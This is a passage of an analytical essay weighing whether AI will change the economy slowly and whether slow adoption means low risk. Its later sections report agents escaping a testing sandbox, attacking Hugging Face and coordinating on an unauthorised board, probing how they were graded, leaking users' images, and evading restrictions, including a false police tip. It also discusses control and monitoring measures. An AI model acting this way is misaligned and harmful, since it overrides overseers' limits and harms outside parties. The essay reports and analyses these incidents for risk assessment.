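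The third class shows that a long historical record can also point to acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer examined estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For most of that time, population grew faster the larger it already was. He explained this by assuming that more people have more ideas, and that better technology then feeds more people. In its simplest form,

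growth in population each year = c × (population)²,

where c is a constant. Each time the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the total never exceeds 200 years. The equation therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which means that it must fail before then.

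Kremer also used isolated regions as evidence. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. The larger regions began with more people, and by 1500 they were also more densely populated and had more advanced technology, as his theory implies. But the comparison covers very few regions, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well, and the figures for early populations are rough guesses. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed because richer people have fewer children, even though population has kept rising.

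The pattern matters for AI because a company can copy a program far faster than a population can grow. If AI systems produced ideas as additional researchers do, more computers could bring more ideas, more income and then still more computers. This argument relies on another resemblance premise, this time between AI and people. Whether the premise is true depends on whether AI can do research, which we can't learn from Kremer's data. A forecaster who prefers Kremer's record to David's therefore still needs evidence from machine learning, but to establish different facts about AI.

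### Starting beliefs

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026) argues that people's conclusions may depend mostly on what they already believed, if history and argument leave so much open. The economist Matt Clancy almost certainly wrote it, since the writer is sceptical about explosive growth and took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on the subject, in which Clancy argued the sceptical side against the researcher Tamay Besiroglu.

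The essay's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and 80 experts on AI. They estimated, among many other things, the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The organisers shared each group's arguments with the other and gave prizes for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged participants to understand those arguments.

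| | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The experts' median began at five times the superforecasters' and ended at ten times (the essay says twelve). The institute then recruited 22 people with opposed views on AI for a more intensive exercise. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise each other's arguments in a form the other side accepted, but their forecasts did not converge either.

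Asterisk concludes that the arguments are weak. It gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's growth model, in which growth either explodes or continues much as before, depending on the assumptions. Someone who already found one set of assumptions implausible has little reason to change their mind after seeing the model's graph. Their initial beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it directly about AI.

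The failure to converge is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The superforecasters' probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the experts' 25% means odds of 1 to 3, which are 6.3 times higher. Suppose both groups hear a fairly strong argument and agree that it triples the odds of explosive growth. The superforecasters move to 14% and the experts to 50%, but their odds still differ by a factor of 6.3. Stronger evidence is that the experts' median did not move and the superforecasters' median moved further from theirs.

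AI Frontiers more hopefully attributes the differences between growth forecasts to three specific assumptions that already have testable consequences. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person's starting beliefs may decide which assumption seems natural, and data may eventually show that the assumption was wrong.

If starting beliefs matter this much, an economist risks counting the same history twice. She may begin with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of slow change because growth has been steady for 150 years and earlier technologies took decades to spread. If she then treats electrification as fresh evidence and multiplies her odds by nine, she reaches 81 to 1, or almost 99%, without having learned anything new. Her starting odds already reflect the history she knows, so she shouldn't raise them again because of it.

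Someone can start out expecting AI to affect the economy slowly without doubting its abilities. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" before growth responds even to very capable AI, so a breakthrough changes their view much less than it would change the view of someone who expected AI to disappoint. Their view depends less on evidence about machine learning, but the lags that followed the introduction of much less capable machines can't establish it alone.

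### The case for history as a default

The historical evidence can still serve as a starting point for forecasts. The guide describes its framework as a "historically grounded default" against which people can compare more exceptional accounts. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reaches a similar starting point from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The extraordinary claim here is that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years, and it is reasonable to begin by doubting it.

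The opposing view also needs a premise about what AI is like. theahura argues that the burden of proof has moved to those who say AI can't acquire every human ability. That is fair after the past year's results, but it doesn't necessarily shift the burden of proof about how fast AI will spread. The claim that very capable AI would overcome licensing rules and office politics has no track record.

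Forecasts based on trends in AI also rely on the past. Williams cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024. Over the next two years, it would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and more than 100-fold if it doubled every three and a half. Anyone who extends the trend therefore faces a reference class problem too, because they have to choose which period to extend and assume that these tasks resemble ordinary jobs.

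So far, forecasters who relied on ordinary expectations have predicted AI's abilities badly. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted AI's abilities much better in a scenario he wrote in 2021. But Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, and that he conceded this. One writer's scenario is a small sample, but it is some evidence for their central claim that what a technology can do is a poor guide to how people will use it.

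A default should be hard but possible to overturn. Someone who begins 90% sure that AI resembles past technologies, and then sees a result that is three times as likely if it doesn't, should fall to 75%. A second such result would take them to 50%, and a third to 25%. At 25%, the probability of slow change in the earlier example is about 53%. This calculation assumes that the three results are independent of one another, and machine-learning results often aren't. If closely related models proved three famous theorems in the same autumn, the proofs should count as much closer to one independent result than to three.

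## Whether slow adoption implies low risk

If AI takes decades to change the economy, it is tempting to conclude that it isn't very dangerous either. In full, the reasoning is:

1. AI causes harm when people deploy it, not while developers are building it.
2. Deployment is slow in high-stakes settings such as hospitals and courts.
3. So institutions have time to notice the dangers and respond.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as part of their core thesis, that harm comes from deployment, and they conclude that people can worry less about how fast capabilities develop. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that regulators could be too late to intervene if adoption were very rapid, but when they wrote it they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

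Yet they don't base their case for safety on slow adoption. The guide says their economic and safety arguments are largely different but share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They therefore think a reader can consistently accept one without the other. For example, an economist could expect decades of slow change and still be afraid of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses them of jumping from the claim that AI's impacts will be gradual to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Whether or not that is fair to them, anyone who feels reassured about AI's safety by the history of electrification is making a similar jump.

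### Control without alignment

To cause a catastrophe, a capable AI system has to gain a lot of power and then act against people's interests. Alignment researchers try to prevent the harmful actions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining that power, by limiting what it can reach and do, whatever its aims are. An AI that handles invoices, for instance, needs no access to the payroll. Other software can monitor it and halt it when it behaves oddly, and engineers can make its actions reversible. According to the guide, this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

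"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that organisations will give AI a consequential job only after it has done well at lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Slow adoption does help here, because it gives people more chances to catch such faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor use history to address the risk that companies will skip precautions to get ahead of their rivals. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines competed by neglecting safety while other people bore the harm, until regulation made the companies pay for it. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

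This record is encouraging about whether institutions respond but less so about when, so having time is not enough to keep risk low. The races in meatpacking and mining lasted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say social media has gone worse than self-driving cars, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act.

The other part of their argument is resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope with unexpected developments. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly guard against biological weapons by screening orders for the necessary materials. Such defences don't depend on knowing the attacker's aims, so they would also offer some protection against a misaligned AI.

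### Misuse by a few people

A gang that uses AI to break into hospital computers doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise, or for other gangs to adopt AI. A few skilled attackers could therefore do a great deal of damage while national adoption figures stayed low.

Defences, on the other hand, do have to spread. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against a hospital with old defences and 1% of the time against one with new, AI-assisted defences. If d is the share of hospitals with new defences, then

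share of attacks that succeed = (1 − d) × 10% + d × 1%.

In this example, 82 of 1,000 attacks on hospitals succeed if a fifth of hospitals have the new defences, and 28 succeed if four-fifths do. The same caution that protects patients from a hasty AI diagnosis would therefore leave their records exposed for longer.

Some defences can spread much faster than hospitals usually change. Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, and one repair can protect everyone who installs the update. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour. By September 2026 they were less sure, writing in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that more capable agents could plausibly upset that balance and calling for urgent action.

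### Incidents during testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Thousands of agents escaped, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan say the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

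OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security. In response to the incident, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper called on people to reject the normal-technology view.

Meta also reported in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which its agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

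On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its security improvements, another agent escaped and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when it restarted.

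Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than two sets of cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to *Fortune*, one of the submissions was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

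These incidents are counterexamples to the first step of the reasoning. They happened during developers' own testing and internal use, so slower adoption by hospitals or law firms would not have prevented them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* contradicted that step, stating that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

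Counting an agent as deployed whenever it has tools and internet access, even inside a laboratory, could make the first step true. But it would make the second step false, because a developer can give a new model both on the day training ends. Recursive self-improvement would also begin in these laboratories.

### Whether the incidents were contained

Kapoor and Narayanan published their response six days before the September escape. They concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

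They still think most of their framework has held up. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the main failure was that OpenAI didn't use them. They also see support for their view that dangers will appear gradually. The agents misbehaved publicly while they were far from being able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce.

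Others go further in playing down the incidents. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted the agents properly. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) objects to words such as "rogue", which make software sound like a person. Both may be right about the language, but an agent does the same damage to the company it breaks into whether it is called "rogue" or badly restricted, and it can do that damage without having any customers.

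There is fairly good evidence that the damage was limited, though that is harder to argue for the leaked images. In September OpenAI said it was reviewing what its agents had done on US government websites over the summer, and it warned the agencies involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and that the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact on its website. The September escape that OpenAI reported was also far smaller than the July one, though the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

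Ordinary safeguards can improve. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, whereas the July attack had gone on for days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any continuation of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. But the gap that appeared in September, after the first round of improvements, suggests that control is harder than the 2025 guide implied. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will require research, better tools and changes inside companies. They remain cautiously optimistic and want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

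Their argument about gradual dangers also has a weak point, which is that a small incident is a useful warning only if people notice it. These agents were easy to notice partly because they concealed their actions badly, and more capable agents may do it better. Any reassurance from 2026 therefore depends on how AI capabilities develop, but the argument from slow adoption was supposed to avoid that dependence.

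Institutions might not use the time they have, either. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. OpenAI still stopped its own training twice, even though this put it at some disadvantage, so competition didn't rule out caution. It also said it expected to have to pause again. After the second pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

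### Technologies that were dangerous in few hands

Electrification is the wrong evidence for judging whether slow adoption implies low risk. A faulty motor could kill a worker or burn down a mill, but no single factory's motor could endanger people in another country. Total harm grew roughly with the number of motors, so the history can't show what happens when a technology is dangerous before many people have it.

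Nuclear weapons are a clearer example of a technology that is dangerous even with few users. In August 1945 one country had a handful of them, and the two it used killed more than 100,000 people. Laboratory pathogens are another example. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of the disease, almost certainly after virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Health officials stopped the outbreak, but it had happened when hardly any laboratories still held the virus.

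Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, except for military AI, which their essay does not cover. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations because a lax power industry mainly harms the country that allows it and provokes a backlash there. The 2026 incidents only partly fit this comparison. OpenAI's failures harmed another company and affected government websites in Australia, so some of the harm fell on people who had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

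None of this shows that AI is as dangerous as a bomb or a virus. Only evidence about what AI systems can do would support that comparison. The record of AI incidents so far gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on how AI is used. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the risk of harm has correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and that many harms involved simple, single-purpose systems. But a record of frequent, mostly modest harms is weak evidence about rare, very large ones.

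The table sorts some of the main risks by what makes them grow.

| Risk | What it grows with | What slow adoption does |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | The share of work that firms give to AI | Gives people time to retrain |
| Accidents with AI products | The number of users and what they use AI for | Exposes fewer people before developers find the faults |
| Mass surveillance | The number of organisations that use AI to watch people | Gives legislators time, if they use it |
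| Attacks by criminals | The attackers' skill and the weakness of their targets | Hardly limits attackers, and may delay defences |
| Escapes during testing | The models' capabilities and the developers' precautions | Almost nothing |

The argument that slow adoption implies low risk works best for job losses. If a firm needs ten years to reorganise around AI, most of the jobs that depend on the old organisation should last for much of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, widespread social risks like this one are far more important than catastrophic ones.

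A risk that grows with use can still arrive early, because slow adoption in hospitals and courts doesn't mean slow adoption everywhere. The guide notes that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that people develop or deepen while talking to chatbots that flatter them. Millions of people could start talking to a chatbot without any institution having to change first.
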